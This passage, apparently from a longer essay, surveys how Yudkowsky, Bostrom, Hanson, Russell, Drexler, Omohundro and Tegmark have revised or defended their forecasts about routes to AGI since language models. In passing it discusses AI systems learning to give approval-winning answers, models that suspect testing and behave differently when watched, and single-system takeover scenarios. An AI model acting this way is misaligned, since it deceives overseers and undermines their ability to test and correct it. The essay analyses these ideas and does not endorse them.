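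Gwern is right about the wording, since Yudkowsky spoke about transformers and not neural networks in general. But this narrower doubt is in some ways harder to excuse than the one from 2008, when neural networks had achieved little. By 2021 Yudkowsky had seen AlphaGo and GPT-3, and he still expected AGI to need something besides more layers. He may still be right. He told Fridman only that the method had passed the point where he expected it to stop, not that it would reach AGI by itself, though at least one puzzled listener thought he had changed his mind about that.

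In the same interview, Yudkowsky also admitted that AI had not developed quite as he had expected, though this admission has had less attention. He had expected more discoveries on the scale of the transformer, then a final one, followed by a system that was clearly a general intelligence. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably used much the same architecture as GPT-3 with about twenty times as much computing power. He described the result as "on the threshold and neither here nor there", perhaps barely a general intelligence or perhaps a narrow one.

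One listener took this to mean that AI was arriving more gradually than Yudkowsky had predicted. That is a fair inference about the period up to GPT-4, which Christiano's picture fit better. Yudkowsky didn't say whether he still expected a jump later. He concluded that GPT-5 might indisputably be a general intelligence, and that it would be harder to turn back if companies built it into the economy.

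He said more about the cause of the mistake in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that April. In 2012, he said, he would not have named large language models as the way forward, and they were more "uncannily semi-human" than he could justifiably have predicted then. Systems had also stayed strange and nearly human for longer than he had pictured. He thought he could, to some extent, have seen the mistake coming. It was easier to imagine a machine with every ability than one with only some, although the abilities were always going to arrive in some order.

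This explains why he failed to imagine something like GPT-4, but not why he had told people to find a theory of intelligence first.

Later that month he gave a six-minute talk at TED, printed in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). It contains the guess that Bouchard noticed, that zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer would be needed. He called this a wild guess and said nobody knew how to calculate the timing. The low end allows that existing methods might be enough, which he had apparently doubted on Bankless two months earlier, while the high end matches what he told Fridman he had expected all along. He had therefore become less confident that existing methods would fall short, but he hadn't committed himself to the view that scaling would be enough.

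He also told the TED audience that he considered himself to have failed. He meant that he had started working on alignment two decades earlier so that people would be less rushed later, but they were in a desperate rush anyway.

### What he did not concede about danger

None of these admissions was about danger. Throughout the interviews, Yudkowsky separated how capable language models would become from whether anyone could control them. He could have underestimated their capabilities and still be right that nobody can control the most capable ones. If AI is easier to build than he expected and just as hard to align, the situation is worse than he thought.

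He also denied that training on human text makes the problem easier. Patel's description of their conversation, quoted in *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast* (2023), lists "why LLMs make alignment harder" among its subjects. When Fridman suggested the training data contained something deeply human, Yudkowsky called the text a mere shadow of humanity. He said an alien could learn from it what people are like inside, but training a system to predict the next word would not make it a human mind. At TED he objected to training a system by having people press thumbs up whenever things seem to go right. He argued that the system may behave well in situations like those it trained on, but people have no assurance about what it will want once it is smarter than they are.

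Yudkowsky told Fridman that approval causes the same problem for anyone who hopes weaker AIs will help align stronger ones, because a weak AI learns to give whatever answer wins approval. A listener replied that sometimes only the correct answer will win approval. For example, anyone can check that the cube root of 148,877 is 53. This is a good reply for problems whose answers are easy to check, but it is still an open question how much of alignment is like that.

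Yudkowsky made his most general statement about his own errors in the Bankless interview. He compared AI to a rocket and said it would be surprising if a mistake about the rocket made it go twice as high on half the fuel and also made it easier to steer. When people misunderstand something difficult they are trying to build, he argued, the mistake usually makes it blow up. If that is right, finding errors in his picture of AI should not make anyone feel safer.

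Something very like the case that Yudkowsky's rocket comparison treats as surprising had already happened. Neural networks had become much more capable than he expected, and their builders had done without the theory of intelligence he thought they would need. His mistake about capability was therefore of the kind he says is rare, which is some reason to give his general rule less weight. It doesn't settle whether he was also wrong about how hard AI is to steer.

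### The book and its supplement

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. By then their institute had turned to raising the alarm. MIRI (2025) said in a fundraising appeal that until about 2022 it had mainly done technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. Yudkowsky had argued for this change at TED, where he said he had no realistic plan and called for an international ban on large training runs.

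*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025) is the part of the book's online supplement closest to Yudkowsky's old dispute with the connectionists. In it, he and Soares write that AI has recently advanced because people found ways to "grow" it, not because they came to understand intelligence better, and that attempts to understand intelligence itself met with years of dead ends and stagnation. This is a considerable admission from Yudkowsky, who announced in 2000 that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. But they present it as the history of a field and do not mention that he made such attempts himself, or that he had warned others against going ahead without a theory.

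Yudkowsky still thinks a theory of intelligence is possible. The same human brain can design both a stone axe and a nuclear reactor, so he infers that some common pattern lies behind both and that people could learn what it is. He also points to progress such as mathematical accounts of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and to the chess program Deep Blue, whose hand-written code people can read line by line. ChatGPT may stay hard to understand for decades, but he thinks this shows only that one particular mind is messy.

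Yudkowsky's old demand for an understanding of intelligence has become narrower. He and Soares now accept that companies can make very capable systems without it, but they say that trying to scale something like ChatGPT to superintelligence would be an extremely bad idea. They write that their core argument does not depend on whether anyone can understand intelligence, because a machine that nobody could ever understand might still kill everyone. The question matters to them mainly for deciding what people should do once the race to build superintelligence stops.

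This is a reply to people who doubt that intelligence can be understood. It does not explain why the authors were wrong about the method or what else they might have wrong. Soares came closest to answering these questions in 2020, when he left open whether the theory behind MIRI's project was flawed. Yudkowsky did so in his interviews with Fridman and Patel, though elsewhere he has claimed to have done better than Hanson. Neither seems to have written a full answer, and Yudkowsky does not seem to have added to his concessions in 2026.

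| Date | Concession | Exact scope | What he says it does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Soares, speaking for himself and Yudkowsky, says their search for a basis other than gradient descent largely failed (MIRI) | The project begun in 2017; he leaves the cause open | Their pessimism about most other alignment proposals |
| March 2023 | Stacking transformer layers went further than he expected (Fridman interview) | Progress up to GPT-4; he does not say that scaling alone will reach AGI | A system trained to predict human text is not a human mind |
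| March 2023 | He expected more separate discoveries and a clearer arrival of general intelligence (Fridman interview) | How GPT-4 came about; he does not rule out a later jump | A successor could be harder to turn back from |
| April 2023 | He would not have named language models in 2012, and pictured a shorter nearly human stage (Patel interview) | His picture of the order in which abilities would arrive | Alignment is hard, and language models make it harder |
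| April 2023 | He failed to get alignment work far enough along in time (TED talk) | His efforts since 2001, not his theory of the danger | Without a ban on large training runs, he expects everyone to die |
| 2025 | With Soares, he says attempts to understand intelligence met dead ends while growing AI succeeded (*Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*) | The field as a whole; they do not mention his own forecasts | The core argument for danger, and the need for understanding to make superintelligence safe |

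## What have Bostrom and other early writers said about the route since language models arrived?

Bostrom has had less to retract than Yudkowsky. In 2014 he ranked AI ahead of brain emulation and left the method open, so the arrival of language models contradicted him less clearly than it did people who had called for a theory first. He has also said less than Yudkowsky about which route would lead to AGI first. His interviews since 2023 have mostly covered how fast AI is moving, whether anyone can control it and what life would be like if all went well. Of the other early writers, Max Tegmark has openly admitted a mistake, Stuart Russell thinks language models are at most part of the answer, Eric Drexler has adapted his earlier view to fit them, and Steve Omohundro has turned to a remedy.

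### Bostrom on how AI developed

In a late 2023 interview for the magazine UnHerd, Florence Read asked Bostrom how close AI was to escaping human control. He said that no obvious barrier would necessarily stop systems from reaching that level within a year or two, though he did not call this the most likely outcome. He said the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had produced new abilities, and nobody knew what the next step would do.

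He also brought up "grokking", a word researchers had used for small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to get new ones right. Bostrom used it more loosely, for a model that improves slowly until it has enough neurons or examples to learn the underlying principle, and then improves very fast. Grokking only weakly supports Yudkowsky's claim, which Christiano disputed, that AI would advance in a jump. Sudden gains on many separate tasks can still add up to smooth progress overall.

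Bostrom came closest to judging the route in a 2025 podcast, Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom*. He said people had possibly found "a large component of the secret sauce" that makes the human brain capable of general learning. He based this on the many forms of generality that large transformers share with the brain, and he saw no sign that they had reached a ceiling. In 2014 he had left open how far AI would imitate biology, but he now apparently thought that a design only loosely inspired by the brain might already have much of what general learning requires.

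He then compared brains with computers. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times, and a data centre isn't limited to the size of a skull. This comparison would hold equally well if the first AGI were an emulation or a hand-written program, and only his remark about transformers concerns the method.

The pace of development seems to have struck Bostrom most. Al-Sibai, in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him telling The London Standard in 2025 that he was "quite impressed by the speed of developments". That expresses mild surprise but doesn't concede that his dates were wrong, since in 1998 he had already made a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. Al-Sibai also writes that he had mostly been guessing when he wrote *Superintelligence*, and that some of his ideas were changing. The claim about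 guessing is her paraphrase, and it is hard to reconcile with the podcast, where he said it had seemed quite predictable in 2014 that AI would eventually get this far.

Bostrom's claim in the book about language is easier to test than his ranking of the routes, because it concerns the order in which abilities would arrive. He wrote that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would in all likelihood already have general AI, or be "a very short step" from it (shkspr.mobi, *Book Review*, 2026). The reviewer thinks this was slightly wrong, because computers can now interpret most of what people write but, in the reviewer's opinion, have not reached general intelligence or sped up art and science.

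Bostrom could reply that the models don't yet understand language as well as an adult does. He could also say that the short step is under way, since models that began by predicting text have gone on to write and run programs. I find the second reply more persuasive, but it defends only part of the claim. Fluent language came early, whereas the passage suggests it would come at the end, more or less together with everything else. For several years people have used systems that converse easily and still fail at things most adults can do. Yudkowsky told Patel he had made much the same mistake when he pictured machines with every ability at once. Bostrom does not seem to have commented on the passage.

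Quillette's reviewer judged in 2024 that language models would probably be part of a superintelligence, but left open whether they could achieve it alone. Bostrom has said roughly the same. Neither his 2014 chapter nor his later remarks commit him to the view that text prediction is enough.

### Whether the present route is safer

In 2014 Bostrom complained about methods that work without deep understanding, and his complaint applies to what is now the leading route to AGI. In an interview that Coda Story published in autumn 2025, he imagined how people might look from above: "ape-like humans running around building super-powerful machines they barely understand". But he also said that, relatively speaking, "we've been quite lucky so far".

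He gave two reasons for this. First, many of the early staff at the leading AI companies had thought seriously for years about superintelligence and alignment, which is unusual among technology founders. Second, the effects of AI had so far been mostly good, from spam filters to help with programming. He expected the benefits to keep outweighing the harms until the final stage, when the outcome would be much less certain. Neither reason depends on neural networks being easier to control than the alternatives.

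Bostrom told Read that the hard part of alignment is finding a method that keeps working once the system is smarter than the people using it, an answer he would also have given about a seed AI. People may no longer understand what such a system is doing or why, and they might have to get the method right on the first try.

In the Young and Profiting interview, Bostrom applied a classification from his book to current systems. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a task it is given, and a sovereign pursues an open-ended aim in the world on its own. He said language models had in effect been oracles, and he mentioned OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent released shortly before the interview, as an example of the move towards systems that carry out tasks.

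Bostrom warned that even an oracle, which sounds like the safest of these, might develop goals that nobody intended, because the job people give a system doesn't determine what happens inside it. Answering a question can require many intermediate steps, as when a scientist who wants to find out whether a drug is safe has to make plans, win a grant and hire a team. He added that developers often train AIs in simulated environments, so a sufficiently capable AI would have good reason to wonder whether its situation was real. He thought there were already faint signs of this. If he is right, people will learn less from testing such systems, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

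In *Interview with Nick Bostrom* (undated, probably 2026), Raskin asked Bostrom whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so prominent. Bostrom replied that it would have been better if his worries had turned out to be false. He said that as AI came closer, there did seem to be big difficulties with alignment, which he called "an unfortunate vindication".

He didn't say which difficulties he meant, and how much credit he should get depends on the answer. Models that resist correction or pursue goals nobody gave them would be close to what he warned about, while models that mainly make things up or flatter their users would have an alignment problem only in a much looser sense. In either case, the credit is for predicting danger, which someone could do without knowing how people would build the machines.

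Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risks at the think tank GCRI, is less sure that Bostrom's picture of the danger has held up. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and converts the Earth into paperclip factories. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) reports that Baum considers this style of forecast outmoded. Baum thought AI was heading towards many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over. He felt it would be a little harsh to call the old forecast a mistake, because hardly any meaningful AI existed when Bostrom made it, and he allowed that the technology might turn back towards a single system.

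Baum was speaking of highly agentic AI, and the shift toward it may already have begun, since companies have been working hard to make language models act on their own. His point about the number of systems is stronger, because several companies have systems of broadly similar ability, and nothing so far resembles a single program pulling far ahead of the rest of the world.

Bostrom's own institute also had a small part in the development of large language models. Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after spending time there, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers came to use this method on nearly all large language models. Yudkowsky criticized this kind of training by approval at TED.

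### Bostrom's change of subject

In 2024 Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, about life after superintelligence has gone well, and interviewers began asking what had changed his mind. He told Ough that people could now see things more clearly, "but there has been no fundamental shift in my thinking". He said that explaining the risks had seemed urgent in 2014, and that it now seemed time to describe the benefits. Levy asked him a similar question in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, published in Wired in May 2026. Bostrom called himself "a fretful optimist" and said this was consistent with a real possibility of things going wrong.

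Bostrom was answering a question about how hopeful he felt when he made the remark to Ough. He wasn't defending everything in *Superintelligence* or saying that its account of the routes needed no changes. In the same conversation he said he had become more aware of how much people don't know, and that some of it could radically change the overall picture.

Bostrom's preferences do seem to have moved. In 2014 he leaned towards enhancing human intelligence before building AI. In 2023 he told Read that he would like AI to come before any radical revolution in biotechnology. Suppose advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI each carry some risk of killing everyone. If they arrive in that order, humanity has to survive all three. If AI arrives first and goes well, Bostrom thinks it could handle the risks from the other two. If each risk were 10%, an invented figure, the chance of survival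 would be about 73% with AI last and 90% with AI first.

He admitted that this was too simple, because people also need time to prepare for AI. The two preferences are in tension, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because some kinds of enhancement might not need a revolution in biotechnology. He didn't mention the earlier preference when he stated the later one.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows the same change. It is about when to launch superintelligence, while his 2014 writing was also about which kind to hope for. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will otherwise die, so this isn't necessarily his view of what would be best overall.

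A defender of Bostrom could argue, with good support from his book, that he left the method open on purpose. But he doesn't seem to have made this argument himself or published a new ranking of the routes.

### Russell on the missing pieces

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs. These included a real grasp of language and common sense, and ways to build new concepts on old ones and to plan far ahead in large steps. He didn't expect computing power to provide them, because running a badly designed algorithm on a faster machine only produces the wrong answer sooner.

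In 2023, after ChatGPT, Russell described language models as one piece of the puzzle of AGI and said that nobody yet knew what shape the piece was. So he accepts that they matter, but he thinks companies are on a detour to the extent that they are relying on larger models alone.

Some of Russell's evidence comes from the board game Go. He was on a team that trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it played poorly by ordinary standards. It let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Human players learned to do the same without a computer's help. Russell concluded that KataGo had never properly learned what a connected group of stones is, which any beginner understands.

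This is good evidence that a network can perform at a superhuman level while lacking a basic concept. It's weaker evidence that language models will stall, because KataGo was superhuman in ordinary play despite the gap, and an AI might do most human work with similar gaps. Russell's 2019 list has also held up unevenly. It included language, where developers have since made enormous progress. They did so mostly by adding data and computing power, which he had thought would not be enough, to a network design that already existed when he wrote.

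Russell's safety objection to language models applies whether or not they stall. People write to persuade, to sell things or to be liked, and he worries that a system trained to imitate their writing will acquire such aims and pursue them for itself. He would prefer machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, stayed at Bostrom's institute until it closed, as Ough records. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he expected a growing range of AI services, each built for a limited task, and argued against picturing advanced AI as one agent with one goal. Some services would design and test others, so AI could speed up its own development without any single program rewriting itself.

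Language models fit Drexler's picture only partly. Companies sell AI as a service, and researchers use existing models to help build new ones. But a single model can now translate, program and give advice, which looks more like the broad general ability he had thought unnecessary than his collection of specialised systems.

He dealt with this in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), an essay on using AI for large and consequential tasks. A general model can play many roles, so people can have some copies propose plans and others criticize them, then make the decision themselves. On this view, even a model with very broad abilities need not have a lasting goal of its own. The essay develops his earlier argument more than it retracts it. The approach depends heavily on the critics being independent, because copies of one model may share the same blind spots and approve each other's bad plans.

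### Omohundro's proofs and Tegmark's admission

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose 2008 paper argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, has concentrated on making AI safe, however it is developed. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, suggest letting a neural network learn, then using other AI tools to extract what it has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program. Another tool would look for a mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification. Finding the proof might take a very powerful AI, but a short, simple program could check it, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

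If this worked, neural networks would be a step toward something closer to the readable programs that Yudkowsky once wanted. But a proof covers only what people have written down. Engineers can specify that a program must never reveal a password, but they don't have a complete description of a human body or an economy, or an agreed definition of harm. No one appears to have turned a whole large language model into a readable program, either. Omohundro's proposal is therefore a reason to hope that the present route could lead somewhere safer, but he says little about whether he had expected that route.

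Tegmark has been more direct about his own expectations. In a 2023 TED talk, he said that things had gone even worse than he had feared when he warned about superintelligence at TED five years earlier. That April he told Fridman that AGI was proving easier to build than he had thought. Many people had assumed they would first have to work out how the brain produces intelligence. Tegmark compared building AGI with flight, where inventors built aeroplanes long before anyone could build a good mechanical bird.

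In 2008, Yudkowsky had used flying machines to argue that builders need a theory first. His comparison is compatible with Tegmark's, because an inventor can understand lift without copying a bird. But developers built language models without copying a brain or having a theory, so only Tegmark's comparison fits what happened. Tegmark didn't find this reassuring, because an easier route leaves less time to work on safety. The Future of Life Institute, which he had helped found, had already published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

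## How has Hanson defended his forecast that brain emulations come first?

Earlier in the same month as that letter, Hanson had argued against slowing AI down. He thought people knew too little about future AI systems to learn much yet about controlling them, and he feared that regulation would stop progress altogether. Of the three main early writers, he has stayed closest to his original route. He still gives emulations a substantial chance of being the first human-level AI. Yudkowsky has said that language models went further than he expected, but Hanson doesn't seem to have said the same.

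Hanson has argued that brain emulations may well arrive before any other human-level AI, and that they will transform the economy whenever they arrive, even if other AI already does much of the world's work. He has been much more confident in the second claim, and his highest estimate, 80%, is for that one.

### Why copying a brain might be quicker

Hanson's argument begins with how software improves. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with a group that studies the future of AI, he said that most of the value in tools comes from specific ones. He expected intelligence to be similar, a large collection of tools of which none is fully general. Living things and industrial economies improve through many small changes, although academics often reduce a subject to a few simple principles. For example, he thought nobody could yet reproduce everything an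 insect does, even with as much computing power as its brain, because an insect reliably handles many small problems in a messy environment.

He supported this with the history of innovation. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Citations of research papers follow a similar pattern in every field, with a few papers getting a great many but accounting for a fairly small share of the total. He added that big ideas usually need many smaller ones before they work.

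The locomotives are stronger evidence than the citations, because a citation shows that one researcher mentioned another's paper but is a poor measure of how much the idea improved a working system. Hanson acknowledged that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations don't show.

In a blog post apparently from early 2019, Hanson compared the brain's software with the kind people write. Programmers divide a large program into modules that communicate only in limited, well-defined ways, so that someone can build or replace one part without understanding the rest. This keeps programs small and quick to build, but Hanson thinks it also makes them decay faster as people keep changing them. He believes the brain's software is much more closely integrated and relies more on abstraction. He concluded that for a long time it would take unrealistically large investments to make artificial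 software as good as brains at what brains do best.

An emulation avoids this work by copying the brain's software whole. If a job calls for a thousand small skills, many of which nobody has noticed or written down, programmers would have to supply them one at a time. An emulation of someone who does the job well would have them all from the start. Emulations could therefore reach human level in all jobs while other software still fell short in some.

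Hanson also thinks emulation would remove an unfair advantage that computers now have. Computer hardware keeps getting cheaper and faster, but human brains don't, so a machine can replace a person even if its software is worse than the brain's. Ems would run on the same hardware as the software they compete with, and he expected them to take back many of the jobs that people had lost to computers.

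All this is a reason emulations could come first, but the forecast also needs an estimate of how soon people will be able to scan and simulate a brain. Copying brains has no advantage if other software matches human abilities before then. Hanson has defended his forecast mostly by arguing that other software will improve slowly.

### Why he doubts that one team will invent AGI

Slow accumulation would matter much less if one or two insights could make a machine good at nearly everything. In the same blog post, Hanson described a scenario in which a single research team finds such insights and quickly builds a system that does almost all mental work better than any existing human or machine. He called this scenario crazy, though not impossible, and thought only a small minority of people should assume or explore it. Computer science has had large advances, but he saw none in its history remotely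 that large.

Hanson's post *AI risk, again* (3 March 2023) set out what else would have to happen for one small project to overtake the rest of the world. The project would have to keep its key innovation from every competitor while its power exploded. Its system would have to be far smarter in nearly all important areas, extremely good at managing its own enormous internal organisation, and an agent with its own plans rather than just a tool. Hanson granted that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation, but he said that these were the three biggest innovations in history and that each time a large part of the existing world grew together.

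Hanson's doubts about a single breakthrough also affect when he expects AGI. In the interview with AI Impacts, he supposed, for illustration, that human-level AI was two centuries away on average. If it depended on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year would be about 0.5%, as in any other year. If it depended on a long series of small improvements, with only half made so far, the chance for next year would be far lower. He thought reality was more like the second case, because researchers with long experience of AI said they were not close. In 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several.

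The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't favor emulation in particular. Scanning and simulating a brain also takes many separate advances, so anyone who applies the same reasoning to emulation should ask how many of those advances people have made.

### What the 80% refers to

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that he expected his analysis to be usefully informative about at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 5% without assuming that they would. Because he gave both figures as minimums, they didn't commit him to any probability that emulations would come first. If the figures were exact and the book was useless whenever the assumptions failed, they would imply about a one-in-six chance that the assumptions were true.

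In the later blog post, he raised the 5% to 80% and offered to bet at even odds. The bet he described was about what would happen after ems became as cheap as the median human worker, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean he had become more confident that ems would come first. He claimed that, within a certain number of doublings of the economy, ems would for a period earn more than a certain share of world income, and that his book would be a useful guide during that period. He used letters in place of specific values for the number of doublings and the share of income.

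Hanson could win this bet even if emulations came second. If language models led to human-level AI in 2040 and emulations became cheap in 2100, he would still win as long as emulations then earned the agreed share of income and lived roughly as he had described. If nobody ever built a cheap emulation, the bet would never be settled, because he gave no deadline.

He had also relaxed his standard for whether the book was useful. Its scenario had ems doing most of the work, but he now argued that it would still be fairly relevant if they earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. This change helps explain why his new estimate without any assumptions was so much higher than his old minimum of 30% with them, although his confidence had also grown.

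Hanson said his conclusion followed from the idea that no single team would invent AGI, which would leave plenty of jobs for ems. This forecast could prove false if other AI became so cheap and capable that even a perfect copy of a skilled worker couldn't earn a living. But the 80% is not his probability that emulations will be the first human-level AI.

### What he has said since 2020

By 2022, Hanson was on the edge of the debate he had helped to start. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he recalled being a relative sceptic in the early conversation and said it seemed years since the others had engaged with him.

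Hanson compared the two routes most directly in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short answer for the technology publication Return. The piece is undated but probably comes from around 2022, since it mentions GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems in the news. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He could believe this and still give emulation less than an even chance of coming first, because some third kind of AI might beat them both.

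In the same answer, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was very unsure about the date but "pretty sure" that human-level AI wouldn't come in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on that. He said he had once made the mistake of expecting it soon. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about impressive new AI programs, decided that machines would soon outthink people, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI. He later concluded that similar demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how much more progress is needed.

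That history is a good reason not to trust excitement alone. It is a weaker reason to think current methods will fall short, because if AI ever reaches human level, the demonstrations just before then will also follow a long line of disappointments.

Hanson sounded less committed to emulation in *AI risk, again*. He expected a great economic transition within the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought AI would be the most likely cause, perhaps as brain emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms", but didn't say which form was more likely.

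Four days later he added a note about language models. Some people say that with enough data and hardware, such models could match or exceed human performance, and could also learn to take actions. Hanson replied that this wouldn't be enough for such a system to explode in power, because it would also need to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI. His reply is relevant to Yudkowsky's fear of a sudden takeover, but it doesn't support the claim that emulations come first. That claim would be false if a language model matched people at every job first, even if its power grew slowly afterwards.

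In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson compared brain emulations with language models, and brains with legacy software, old programs that organisations keep because they are hard to replace. The published outline of the interview then moves from a pause in innovation lasting several centuries to achieving full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. This suggests that he saw a limited period in which people might reach that level of AI before innovation stalled, though the outline gives no probability.

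The pause was central when Hanson spoke again in 2026, for Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*. He said he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future in his book would be "put off for longer than I had hoped". Language models had progressed rapidly for several years, but he gave a reason for the delay other than their having overtaken emulation.

Hanson thinks humanity has damaged the process by which cultures improve. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Now it has a few very large ones, which change much faster and are too rich and peaceful to die out when they go wrong. He considers falling birth rates the clearest sign of trouble. He expects economies to shrink and innovation to slow as populations fall. Groups such as the Amish, who have many children and resist outside influence, might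 eventually replace the present civilisation, and might not value open inquiry. He still expects brain emulations to arrive one day, but perhaps only after somebody has fixed the problem.

He also told Info-Tech that emulation was "not obviously the first kind" of AI people would get, but that he still saw "a substantial chance" of its being the first to reach human level. He didn't put a number on that chance. Shortly afterwards he mentioned a figure of at least 1%, but this was his standard for writing a book on the subject. If the future is worth a hundred books, he said, then a scenario with a 1% chance is worth one of them, and his scenario passed that test.

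Hanson expects population decline to start slowing growth a lot in about twenty years. That would delay language models as well as emulations, so it wouldn't necessarily change which comes first. If anything, it should favour whichever method is already closer to human level. Companies can use the income from today's language models to pay for better ones, while a half-finished emulation earns almost nothing. His explanation for the delay therefore makes it harder to believe that emulations will come first, unless language models stop well short of doing everything people do.

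Hanson doesn't expect the current kind of AI to fully replace people. He told Info-Tech that waves of excitement about AI had come roughly every thirty years for over a century, and that this one was probably not the last. He thought another boom in thirty years might produce machines that could fully replace people. He acknowledged a chance that developers would make the current kind of AI much more widely useful than he expected, "but my bet is no".

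### Whether the defence holds up

Scott Alexander, a blogger who had followed the 2008 debate as it happened, wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading, another name for emulation, so the first AIs looked less likely to be uploaded brains. He added that this probably made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008. Christiano had since taken up the case for gradual progress and defended it without relying on emulation.

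Hanson's best reply would be that Alexander should have compared how far machine learning and brain emulation each still have to go, not how fast they were moving. Machine learning's progress is easy to see because it produces something useful at every stage. Hanson calls ems an all-or-nothing technology. A nearly complete emulation may be no use to an employer, while a complete one could do almost any job. Emulation could therefore look hopelessly behind machine learning until shortly before overtaking it. Hanson doesn't seem to have answered Alexander in these words, but the reply follows from what he has written.

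The reply shows that Alexander's evidence isn't conclusive, but the evidence still carries some weight. Someone who thought in 2008 that the two routes were about equally promising should have come to favour machine learning after seeing it advance so much faster. To reject that conclusion, Hanson needs good reasons to think that language models will stall, or evidence that scanning and simulating brains is further along than it looks.

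Hanson expected software other than emulations to develop slowly, mainly because he thought useful abilities accumulate one small tool at a time. Language models fit this view poorly. One kind of training gave GPT-3 several different skills, and developers later used the same basic method to build models that write programs and solve hard math problems. Hanson had told AI Impacts in 2019 that examples of large innovations making a big difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. A training method that improves so many skills at once is close to the kind of example he described.

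Hanson can fairly point out that this took years of growing investment in hardware and data, along with many refinements by different people, and that several companies now have systems of similar ability. He said much the same about AlphaGo in 2019, when he accepted that it was a sizeable jump but thought it was in line with the previous seventy years of computing.

These facts support Hanson's doubts about one team suddenly inventing AGI, although the whole 2008 debate, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges, included many other claims. They give less support to his emulation forecast, which requires other software to remain far from human level for a long time. It makes little difference to that forecast whether one company or ten eventually reaches that level. Hanson mostly contrasted a single brilliant team with the slow collection of specialised tools. Language models fall somewhere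 between the two, because many teams are improving the same general method.

His comparison between brains and software has a similar problem. He was describing programs that people divide into modules and write by hand. A language model's skills come from training the whole network together, and nobody divides them up in advance. In this respect, the network is more like his picture of the brain than his picture of ordinary software. It also learns many of its skills by imitating human writing, so scanning a brain is evidently not the only way to copy some human abilities. Hanson may still be right that copying these abilities is easier than rebuilding them.

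The strongest remaining part of Hanson's case concerns the variety of human work. He told Info-Tech that current AI does well in fields such as software and math, which have many precise rules, and that he didn't think most ordinary people's jobs were under threat. Alexander reports that in late 2021 Yudkowsky, who disagreed with Hanson about nearly everything else here, also called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow". Models have improved much since then, so the remark is poor evidence about current systems. But Hanson could still be right that abilities learned from text and checkable problems won't extend to all the untidy work people do.

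Hanson would be wrong about the order if human-level AI came from any other source before a working emulation. He has also named evidence that could count against his forecast sooner. He told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by large innovations and by important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates, since such differences might mean that a small change can produce general intelligence. He interpreted the research as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain.

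Yudkowsky reads the same history differently. As Alexander summarises him, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies will try all along to make their products useful. If Christiano is right, Hanson can accept that humans made this jump without expecting machines to make a similar one.

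Hanson prefers to judge how close AI is to displacing humans by how much money it earns. In his answer for Return, he said that people should start worrying once AI earned a large share of what the world pays for work, and that this share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. AI companies' income has grown very quickly since then, though it is still tiny compared with the world's wages. Clever demonstrations can't fool anyone who uses this measure, but it works as a warning only if AI spreads through the economy gradually, which is disputed. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thinks regulation could keep AI out of ordinary use until very late, so that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

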